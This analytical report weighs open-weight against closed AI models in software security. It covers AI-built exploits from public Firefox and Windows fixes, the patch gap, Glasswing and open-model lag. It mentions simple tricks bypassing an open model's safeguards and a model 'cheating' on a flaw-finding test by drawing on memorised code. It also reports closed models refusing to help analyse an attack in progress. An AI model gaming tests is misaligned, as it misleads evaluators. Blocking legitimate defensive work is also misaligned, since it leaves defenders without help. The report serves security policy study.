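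Findings vary widely in how much checking they need. noze cites a CyberGym experiment in which 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed zero-days, or about 84 crashes for each one. That ratio probably overstates the human effort, since only 35 of the crashes still occurred in the latest version of the software, and a program can check that automatically. About four candidates for each real flaw is manageable for one project, but less so across thousands of findings. Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidates by October 2026 and had reviewed about 6,000 of them by hand. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announces a programme that pairs its models with human reviewers, acknowledges that "discovery alone does not protect users" and that maintainers have no more time than before.

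None of these accounts separates reports made with open models from those made with closed ones. Open weights probably increase the number of reports, because they let anyone scan other people's software cheaply and without limits on use. They could also reduce it if maintainers ran the scans themselves before publishing new code. Maintainers know which findings don't matter and can discard them without writing to anyone, and they can fix a real flaw before any user installs it.

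## Do attackers get there before the fix reaches users?

Publishing a fix protects the people who install it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Open-source projects usually add the corrected code to a public repository first, where anyone can compare it with the old code. The new version comes out days or weeks later, and some users take much longer to install it. The patch gap is the time between the fix becoming public and reaching users.

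Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day while the software's maker doesn't know about it, and an N-day once a fix is public. N-days are easier to attack because the fix points attackers to a small piece of code, though attacks only work on users who haven't updated. So when defenders use AI to find and fix thousands of flaws, each public fix also helps attackers find the flaw it repairs.

### From weeks to hours

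Attackers used to need weeks to exploit a flaw after its fix was published. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. When the security company Mandiant studied 25 such flaws, known as N-days, in 2020, it found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites these cases and then tests how much faster Anthropic's closed models can exploit N-days.

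In one test, six models received 18 fixes to the JavaScript engine, the part of Mozilla's Firefox browser that runs the programs in web pages. For each fix, a model first had to make the old version crash in a way that the repaired version didn't. It then had to build an attack that read a file the engine should never be able to reach. Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, managed the first step for 14 fixes and the second for eight. Its first working attack took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Mozilla had taken a median of 19 days to ship these fixes.

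The models on general sale did much worse at the second step, even though Anthropic had turned their safeguards off for the test. Claude Opus 4.8 built two attacks, two other models built one each, and the rest built none.

Xiao and colleagues then tested the models on 21 Windows flaws. Microsoft doesn't publish Windows source code, so the models had to work from the finished program. Mythos Preview still built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each, and no other model built any. Keeping source code secret evidently gives less protection than it used to. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those.

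The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The JavaScript engine ran on its own, without the browser's other layers of protection, and the Windows flaws are only useful to someone who can already run programs on the machine. The models were also told that each change was a security fix, whereas a real attacker has to pick the fixes out from ordinary code changes. In June 2026, few people could use the only model that could do this work in volume.

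### GLM-5.3 against Firefox

By October, an open-weight model could do similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open model, on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. The goal was to create a web page that would send the attacker a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page in Firefox.

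Mozilla puts security fixes in its public code before it ships them, and describes them there as routine improvements. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that researchers gave GLM-5.3 the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever was public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that hadn't yet shipped, but it had to recognise the security fixes and choose its targets without further help. Each attempt could last up to 48 hours.

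GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, and its fastest attempt took about 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The total cost, including early trials and building a realistic test environment, was more than $100,000, or at least $17,000 per version. Someone who already had a working set-up would pay about $1,000 for another attack, while a newcomer's cost would be closer to $17,000.

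The six successes are also not fully independent. Every attack on the most recent versions needed the same unpublished flaw, as well as the one revealed by a fix. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The researchers expect that repair to make similar attacks considerably harder, but they haven't tested the new version.

According to Cornelißen, GLM-5.3 rediscovered the unpublished flaw without help in every attempt. This supports Bachmeyer's view that people who ask models similar questions will get similar answers. It also supports giving defenders open models. Mozilla had been searching Firefox with leading closed models since February and had apparently missed the flaw, so a few runs of GLM-5.3 on Firefox's code might have caught it.

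Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 trying the same approach on Google's Chrome, and it failed. Ament and colleagues say this isn't strong evidence that Chrome would withstand better prompts or a stronger open model. Still, someone who had started with Chrome would have lost a lot of money, so it would be wrong to assume that GLM-5.3 can turn any fix into an attack.

Epoch AI ran GLM-5.3 through commercial services, including Z.ai's own, and none refused or intervened. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would. The companies hosting the model could have watched for misuse but didn't in this case. Better monitoring would help only against attackers who use those services, since anyone with enough chips can run the model privately.

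Ament and colleagues make no claim about how open models affect the overall balance between attack and defence. This is sensible, because the experiment measured only what an attacker could do in the patch gap, not how many flaws Mozilla could have removed with the same model and money.

### Other tests of GLM-5.3

Anthropic's September analysis found GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview at building attacks, with 50 successes in 410 attempts compared with Mythos Preview's 56, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the web-hosting company Donweb. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past the open model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models.

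Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous, but its conclusion that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable agrees with tests by others, including CAISI. The comparison of safeguards matters less than it seems, because retraining can remove safeguards from an open model. Stronger ones would mostly deter people who don't bother to retrain it. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that defenders can benefit from the model.

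The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack in simulated networks, where it had to plan several dependent steps and recover when something failed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once and refused none of the tasks. Irregular had not recorded a better result for an open-weight model, though closed models had begun to make similar progress in December 2025 with GPT-5.2.

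It still could not complete ten of the 13 scenarios, and completing one "at least once" is a low bar. An attacker who can easily retry may not need reliable success, but failed attempts on a real network can alert its defenders.

In a separate test, Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which makes a planted change easy to spot. Closed models did this too. Scores on well-known software may therefore overstate how well a model will help defenders find flaws in code it has never seen, such as a bank's private systems.

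### A simple model of the race

Finding flaws faster doesn't necessarily make users safer, and some invented numbers can illustrate why. Suppose attackers would find a particular flaw at a rate of *a* per year and defenders at a rate of *d* per year, independently and at random times. Once defenders find the flaw, the fix takes *L* years to reach users.

The fix arrives in time only if defenders find the flaw first, which has a probability of d/(a + d), and attackers then don't find it while users are waiting, which has a probability of e^(−aL). The chance that attackers get there first is therefore

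1 − e^(−aL) · d/(a + d)

| Case | a | d | L | Chance that attackers are first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 months | 27% |
| Both sides search ten times faster | 1 | 3 | 3 months | 42% |
| Fixes also reach users ten times faster | 1 | 3 | 9 days | 27% |
| Defenders ten times faster, attackers three times | 0.3 | 3 | 3 months | 16% |

If fixes reached users instantly, attackers would still win 25% of the time in the first three cases, because they would sometimes find the flaw before defenders did. At the starting point, the three-month wait adds only two percentage points. When both sides search ten times faster, the same wait adds 17 points. An equal boost to both sides therefore helps attackers unless fixes also reach users faster.

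The last row shows why the assumption of an equal boost matters. Defenders who improve much faster than attackers can come out ahead even with slow updates.

This version of the model leaves out the patch gap, because attackers in it learn nothing from the fix. Suppose that in the third case the fix is public for the last four of the nine days, and that attackers who read it need a week on average to build an exploit. The chance that they fail to build one in four days is e^(−4/7), or about 56%. The attackers' overall chance of being first rises from 27% to 59%. If the fix is public for only two of the nine days, that chance is 45%, even though users still wait nine days.

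Attackers don't try to exploit every fix, although these figures assume they do. *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports 167 security fixes in Firefox 159 alone, and most of them may be of little use to an attacker. But an attacker needs only one or two useful ones, and GLM-5.3 could choose them on its own.

### Exploited flaws in 2026

The security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly recorded software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, November 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

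The number of exploited flaws has more than doubled, although their share of the total has stayed at 1.4%. That share was fewer than 700 flaws in 2025 and is 1,400 of this year's 100,000, with several weeks still to go. Each exploited flaw can affect a handful of organisations or millions of people, so the harm may have grown by much more or much less.

Changes in how companies count flaws make the comparison harder. Flaws are recorded under identifiers called CVEs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to group many of the memory flaws it found itself under a single CVE but now publishes them separately. They add that companies don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they find internally, so CVE counts are not a reliable measure of security.

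If 20,000 of the flaws recorded in 2026 would not have had their own entries a year earlier, and attackers exploited none of them, the old way of counting would give 1,400 exploited flaws out of 80,000, or 1.75%. A steady share could therefore hide a real increase in the chance that attackers exploit a flaw. The 2026 share may also rise later, since attackers can still exploit flaws that became public in the autumn.

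Most of these flaws were probably never worth an attacker's time, so the 1.4% isn't comparable to the percentages in the race model. The figure also doesn't measure how many attackers used AI, let alone open models.

Some people called October's wave of serious security flaw disclosures "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mentions flaws in GitLab, a widely used system for managing code, and a flaw known as PHP2Shell. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

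A wave of disclosures can reflect hard work by defenders rather than attacks. Lambert takes the strain on responders as a sign that the system is working. Thefts from cryptocurrency companies were common long before these models, as Lambert also points out, so the Binance case is weak evidence of what AI has changed. The wave does make the patch gap more important, because many organisations had to install urgent fixes at the same time.

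### Lambert and Saxe

Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that fears about them were exaggerated. Lambert thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, and expected that break-ins would have increased as an acceleration of an existing problem rather than a sudden jump in risk. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been downloadable for over a month and little seemed to have changed. Donweb reports that Lambert also said nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model as of 6 October.

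By 30 October, disclosures had accelerated, reports of break-ins had increased, and Lambert was less comfortable with the word "fine". Lambert still largely stood by the original argument but now expected a period of expensive and difficult changes in how companies maintain software. Lambert remained fairly calm partly because an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use Epoch AI's Firefox attack, for example, a criminal would also have to get people to visit the malicious page.

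The security researcher Joshua Saxe was much more worried. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written soon after the model's release in June, he argues that attackers who used closed models had to accept that the developer was logging what they did. If the developer caught them, it could learn their methods and targets. An attacker can run GLM-5.2 on eight high-end chips without anyone watching. Saxe expected criminals to start selling private access to such models, as they already sell malicious software and stolen passwords.

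The lack of attacks attributed to open models is weaker evidence than Lambert's argument needs. Developers can report abuse of closed models because they keep logs. Saxe cites Anthropic's reports of an extortion campaign and a spying operation that used its models. No company has similar logs for a model that criminals run on their own hardware. Investigators may find traces afterwards, but they will often be unable to name the model, and statistics on voice fraud have the same limitation.

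A month is also a short test, because WannaCry came almost two months after the fix, and attackers need time to adopt new tools as well as to exploit individual flaws. But four months passed between Saxe's warning and Lambert's second article without the collapse in basic services that some people had feared. If private use of open models had caused widespread damage to hospitals or power grids, people would have noticed it even without knowing which model was responsible.

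The record so far fits the acceleration Lambert describes better than a catastrophe, but an acceleration can still do a lot of harm. The record also fits Saxe's account, which is mostly about removing obstacles for ordinary criminals and spies. That would lead to more fraud, ransomware and quiet theft of information, but these increases are hard to separate from existing trends.

Saxe argues that because attackers can already use GLM-5.2, defenders need wider access to the strongest closed models, even if some attackers get access too. He doesn't conclude that governments should restrict models more tightly. He says defenders had fixed flaws found by the closed models far faster than attackers had exploited new zero-days. That may be true, but it doesn't mean most fixes were fast, since Anthropic still knew of no fix for most of the flaws it had disclosed by November.

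### Shortening the gap

Mozilla and Google now both update their browsers every week. Mozilla had moved its smaller updates from monthly to roughly weekly by early June, and it sped up its main releases in September. The first change came before the release of GLM-5.2, so it can't have been a response to either GLM model. It came after closed models had become good at finding flaws, and it protects users from attackers with any kind of model.

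Weekly updates weren't fast enough to stop GLM-5.3. The six browser versions in Epoch AI's test were current for an average of less than seven days, and the model built its fastest attack in half a day. An attack that takes two days to build would come too late for software that users update daily, but it could work for several days against a browser that updates weekly.

*Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025. Mozilla has also found signs that GLM-5.3 can use some fixes to exploit flaws that stronger models had found. Attackers with a less capable model could therefore use a more capable model's discoveries, as long as their model can read the fix before users install it.

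One answer is to publish less before users have the fix. Mozilla keeps certain tests secret until the fix ships, because a test for a flaw can reveal how it works. It also restricts access to security bug details until most users have updated. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private for as long as possible, though this is awkward for open-source projects, whose contributors normally review one another's changes in public.

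Mozilla also plans to stagger its fixes. Taking over a browser usually requires at least two flaws, one in the part that displays web pages and another that lets the attacker out of the sandbox, a barrier around that part. If Mozilla publishes fixes for the two kinds of flaw at different times, each fix will reveal only part of what an attacker needs. Antipov reports that Mozilla hasn't said when this will start.

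Staggering wouldn't necessarily have stopped GLM-5.3, which attacked the latest versions by combining a published fix with an unpublished flaw. Staggering works best if defenders have already found most of the other flaws, so it complements searching for them with AI.

Even browsers can't be updated immediately. Mozilla needs several days to test a release, and users don't always restart when an update arrives. Companies often wait longer while they check that an update won't break their other software. Xiao and colleagues use Microsoft's Windows Autopatch as an example of relatively quick updating. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the machines in a fleet and forces a restart only on day 11.

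Strangers can read a new fix within minutes. Cornelißen recalls that in August someone scanned a security fix ten minutes after a developer of the OCaml programming language had proposed it. Ament and colleagues advise projects to assume that attackers will use every published fix against the current version.

Browsers are close to the best case because they update themselves and have large security teams. Epoch AI's researchers are more worried about phones and home routers, which can take weeks or months to get a fix. Xiao and colleagues add medical devices and industrial equipment, whose owners may be able to install updates only during planned maintenance. For these devices, they suggest preventing flaws instead of relying on quick fixes, for example by rewriting critical code in languages such as Rust that rule out many memory errors. AI could help with the rewriting, but devices already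 in use would still need an update to get the new code.

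## Would the defences have come as fast without open release?

For much of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their strongest hacking models only to defenders they had chosen, which allows a comparison with open release. The comparison is more useful for software flaws than for faked images and voices, because no developer has run a restricted programme of that size with an image or voice generator.

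### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It let about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software search their own code with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. Six weeks later, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

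Outsiders can't check most of this, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly fix what they find in their own products. The security expert Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it.

Anthropic's own scan of open-source software is easier to follow because the company publishes a running count, though people disagree about how to read it. In the public ledger, VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, which its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls "a staggering failure". Anthropic counts 629 fixes. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the difference: Anthropic includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since published a fix, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status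 "fixed".

Anthropic's figure is the better measure of repairs. By its count, the share of reported flaws that have been fixed has doubled since 22 May, when, according to a message on the Openwall mailing list (2026), the company's dashboard showed 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws. Neither company is neutral, because VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the model that found these ones.

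Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Companies repairing their own code had less trouble because they didn't have to write to a volunteer and wait for an answer. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning service that then ran on a model already on general sale, customers used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws.

### OpenAI's Linux run

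OpenAI also restricts its strongest hacking models. It announced GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 and offered it only to selected customers of a vetted programme called Daybreak Red, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). The company says the model helped find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and 948 in the Linux kernel, the operating-system core used by Android phones and much of the cloud.

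*OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes how the Linux run worked. One group of AI agents picked out the 7% of the code that matters for security and that an ordinary user can reach. Another group read that code and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Further agents triggered 1,724 of them in isolated test machines, then tried to turn the most promising into attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. After merging attacks that relied on the same flaw, OpenAI had 948 distinct flaws and a generated patch for each, at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw.

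A generated patch protects users only after OpenAI's staff have reviewed it, the kernel's maintainers have accepted it, and phone makers have sent it out. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that maintainers are moving quickly, which would be a better record than Glasswing's with open-source projects. Having a patch to start from probably helps maintainers move faster.

Neither company needed to publish any weights to get these results. Glasswing's reports to open-source projects alone outnumber the findings in Z.ai's ledger.

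### How long does the head start last?

Restriction gives defenders a head start only until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has measured that delay for hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested open and closed models on 70 short tasks, from beginner exercises to expert-level problems, with five attempts at each task. AISI then matched each open model with closed models that had done about as well and counted the months between their releases.

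AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert roughly 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 fell further behind on this test than it had on the short tasks. From the two tests together, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

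Three other groups have made similar estimates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined the results of several hacking tests into one scale. Barry did something similar for Epoch AI with the later GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026) looked at general ability instead of hacking in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counting the days open models took to match earlier closed models' scores. AISI has since tested a newer open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

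| Test | Open model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking tests combined | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, hacking tests combined | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models at the time | 6–7 months |
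| AISI, three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best closed models at the time | 93 days |

The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests. A long attack requires a model to keep following a plan for hours, and AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or persistence. Public tests can also overstate the ability of a model that has seen similar problems in training. CAISI found GLM-5.2 well behind Opus 4.6 on its own unpublished software test, although the two were level on hacking.

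Turning scores into months also makes estimates of the lag differ. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in February and its successor scores 80 in April. An open model that scores 75 in August has passed only the February model, so it counts as six months behind, even though it nearly matches the April model. This may be why Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, while Anthropic found that at building exploits it was close to Mythos Preview, which was then less than five months old.

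Measuring how many months open models trail closed ones can also hide capabilities that only the closed models have. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that British and American government testers gave 41 exploit-building tasks to the open model Kimi K3 in July. It never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. Defenders care most about when an open model first reaches that kind of outcome, which an average over many tests won't show.

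### Was that long enough?

Most of these gaps overstate defenders' head start, because attackers could also buy access to Opus 4.5 and 4.6, subject to Anthropic's monitoring. Mythos Preview is a better case because the public never had access to it. About 20 weeks passed between the start of Glasswing and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights.

Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. The true average is probably longer, because a figure calculated six weeks into the programme can't include fixes that took more than six weeks. Installing a fix takes longer still. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's, as reported in an October headline in *Infosecurity Magazine*, which covered VulnCheck's review in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

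Suppose a flaw takes four weeks to check and report and two weeks to fix, and the fix takes 13 weeks to reach most users. That is 19 weeks in total, so only flaws found in the first week of Glasswing would have been fixed for most users by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. The four weeks is a guess, and browsers update far faster than this. But the estimate shows why fixes may not reach most users within 20 weeks, even if that is plenty of time to find the flaws.

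The ledger also supports this. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that on 8 September, less than two weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed and 2,096 as reported to maintainers. The "fixed" count misses some repairs, as the November figures show, but even three times as many fixes would have left most of the reported flaws open.

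Attackers haven't made much visible use of these flaws. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 publicly recorded flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two. The fixes may have come in time, or most of the flaws may never have been worth attacking. A flaw usually gets a public record when there is a fix to announce, so the 442 may leave out the unfixed flaws that most need watching.

The head start clearly helped companies that write, repair and distribute their own software. Mozilla's 271 fixes, for example, reached users months before GLM-5.3 existed. Volunteer projects mostly ended up with a backlog of work.

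### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai compromised by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, giving its partners the model first and using the time for safety checks, according to Baptista and Chen, who covered the launch for Reuters. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

It matters as a precedent, but it was a very short head start. Anthropic gave two weeks as the average time for fixing one serious flaw, so two weeks leaves no time for anyone to install the fix. Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it can enforce that only on its own service.

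A longer delay would have helped defenders more, but only until a stronger model was openly released. The software industry usually keeps a new flaw secret for ninety days. If Z.ai had waited that long, it would have published GLM-5.3 on 12 November, the same month that Moonshot AI published the weights of the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. A three-month delay might therefore have given defenders useful extra time, but another three months would have helped much less.

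### Access without the weights

Defenders often need a model's output rather than the model. Since August 2026, Anthropic has let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Customers get a list of flaws and proposed repairs but can't ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when people can steer a model directly, and much lower when they receive only a suggested patch or a security alert. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software.

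The reasoning is sound, though even a description of an unfixed flaw is useful to an attacker. The service is meant for code the customer owns, but anyone can get a copy of open-source software, so the safeguard depends on checking who is making the request.

Developers can help people build detectors by sharing samples of a model's output, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Most companies could do this now by publishing a few thousand labelled outputs with each new generator, on terms that allow detector training. Given how much 71 clips improved one video detector, such samples would probably give detector builders much of what they get from open weights.

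Samples of a generator's output don't help with defences that have to run part of the generator, such as comparing a suspect picture with its reconstruction or altering a photograph to disrupt editing. For image generators like Stable Diffusion, a developer could publish only the encoder and decoder. The simplest versions of both defences need only those two parts, which can't turn a prompt into a picture on their own.

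Researchers who study a model's dangers need deeper access, and companies can grant it without publishing anything. CAISI, for example, tested Mythos Preview and other closed models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off. But CAISI is part of the US government, and a graduate student has much less leverage. A company that decides who may examine its model can also turn away the people most likely to embarrass it.

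In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose putting such arrangements on a common scale, with developers opening a model further only as evidence builds up that the risks are manageable. This would suit image generators, whose developers seem to have skipped staged release. But it needs agreed standards for what counts as evidence, which Özcan and colleagues found neither companies nor governments had.

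### The case against gatekeepers

Glasswing's two announced rounds covered about 200 organisations, and the newer ones had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Millions of others write or run software that attackers might target. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. In July, closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an attack in progress, which shows that filters can block defensive work even at a well-known technology company.

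Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a reply from Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, who thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different defenders. Delangue's argument fits a company that runs its own models and can reuse what it learns, but a hospital may depend on suppliers for every update.

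Defenders who rely on a closed model also depend on its developer's decisions. For example, OpenAI said that from 29 November it would use content from some personal accounts' sessions in Daybreak Blue, a related security programme, to improve its models. It would do so even for users who had switched off the general setting that allows this. Such a change could give a security team handling secret flaws a reason to leave.

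Defences built on closed models also depend on the developer's government. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic did not restore until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). For almost three weeks, anyone who had built a defence around those models needed a substitute. By coincidence, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days into that period. It was less capable than the withdrawn models, but people who downloaded it could keep using it whatever any government or developer decided.

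One company's or country's restraint doesn't bind the others. Özcan and colleagues point out that one developer can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. The best open models for hacking now come from China, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework doesn't so far cover open models. Restricting access to Mythos didn't keep its capabilities from attackers for good, but the delay of several months let some large companies fix hundreds of flaws each. Uren (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that the release of capable open models made arguing over access to Mythos pointless. A delay can be much less productive when nobody uses it to prepare, as the earlier case of Meta's withheld voice model shows.

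### How close is this to a counterfactual?

Glasswing and the Linux run show that defenders can find and fix many flaws without open weights. They don't show what would have happened without open models, because the prospect of such models was one reason for acting. Anthropic describes Glasswing as a way to give defenders time before similar models become widely available or reach attackers. If nobody had expected anything like GLM-5.3, Anthropic might have shared Mythos Preview later, and its partners might have given the repairs less priority.

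If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights on 7 April, companies outside the first 50 could have searched their own code at once, and those with enough engineers would probably have fixed flaws months sooner than they did. Volunteer projects would have received more reports with no more people to deal with them. Open release would therefore have brought some defences forward, mainly at capable companies that Anthropic had left out, but attackers would have started on the same day as everyone else, so defenders would have lost their whole head start.

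It would help to know how often open and closed models find the same flaws, since a flaw that defenders would have found with a closed model anyway adds nothing to the case for open weights. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that a third of the Linux flaws OpenAI found were being publicly discussed. So other people were apparently finding many of them too, though it's unclear with what tools.

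More than 1,600 of the entries in Anthropic's ledger had become duplicates by November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the duplicates are not evidence of what outsiders found, although VulnCheck took them as a sign that other people were getting to the flaws first.

A direct comparison may become possible. Anthropic and Z.ai both keep public ledgers and have searched the Linux kernel, but they keep most details secret while maintainers work on fixes. As the details come out, researchers could count the flaws that appear in both ledgers and check who found each one first.

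There is less evidence about fakes. GPT-2 remains the closest thing to a controlled release with detectors in mind, but it generated text rather than images or voices. No developer seems to have given detector builders full access to a strong image or voice generator, kept it from everyone else, and measured how quickly good detectors appeared. Researchers could run a smaller experiment cheaply by giving one team a new generator's weights and another team a few thousand of its outputs, then comparing how well their detectors work on fakes that turn up online six months later.

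## Which features predict whether defence keeps pace?

Large companies have fixed many software flaws, but detectors keep falling behind new generators, and people who run open models can leave watermarks out. Researchers proposed explanations for differences like these before most of the models involved existed. They were writing mainly about published research and cyberattacks, so their arguments need some adjustment to fit open weights.

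### When does publishing help defenders?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) responded to the dispute over GPT-2 and Grover. They noticed that both sides borrowed ideas from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker before the public. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and its critics replied that secrecy doesn't make systems secure.

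Shevlane and Dafoe compare what attackers and defenders gain from publication. Either side gains little if it would have got the knowledge anyway or can't use it. Defenders also need an effective remedy that is easy to distribute. Software flaws often have one, because programmers can write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. By contrast, when a researcher published a way in 2003 to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand, building by building.

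Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often more like the locks, because AI imitates people and so exploits social habits. Their example is a fraud in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the phone. People treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, and the habit is too useful to give up easily. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They don't count the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress.

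The record on cloned voices largely supports them, but software no longer looks like an easy case. Developers may be able to write one patch quickly, but not thousands at once, and by November 2026 Anthropic knew of fixes for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported. Releasing a model that finds flaws also differs from disclosing a flaw, because the model's developer doesn't know which flaws people will find with it and so has nobody in particular to warn. The usual argument for disclosure therefore doesn't fully apply to open weights, even in software.

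According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication matters most to people skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Open weights make that group much larger, since running a model takes far less money and skill than training one. The group includes volunteer maintainers and university laboratories as well as ordinary criminals. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly points out that when a capability spreads to cheap models, that doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders benefit. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) emphasises that effective use also takes computing power, data, people and working routines, so a download alone isn't enough for either side.

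### Attack first, defence later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both put in more effort. In their model of software flaws, a program has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D, each at random. The expected number that attackers know about and defenders don't is

A × (N − D) / N

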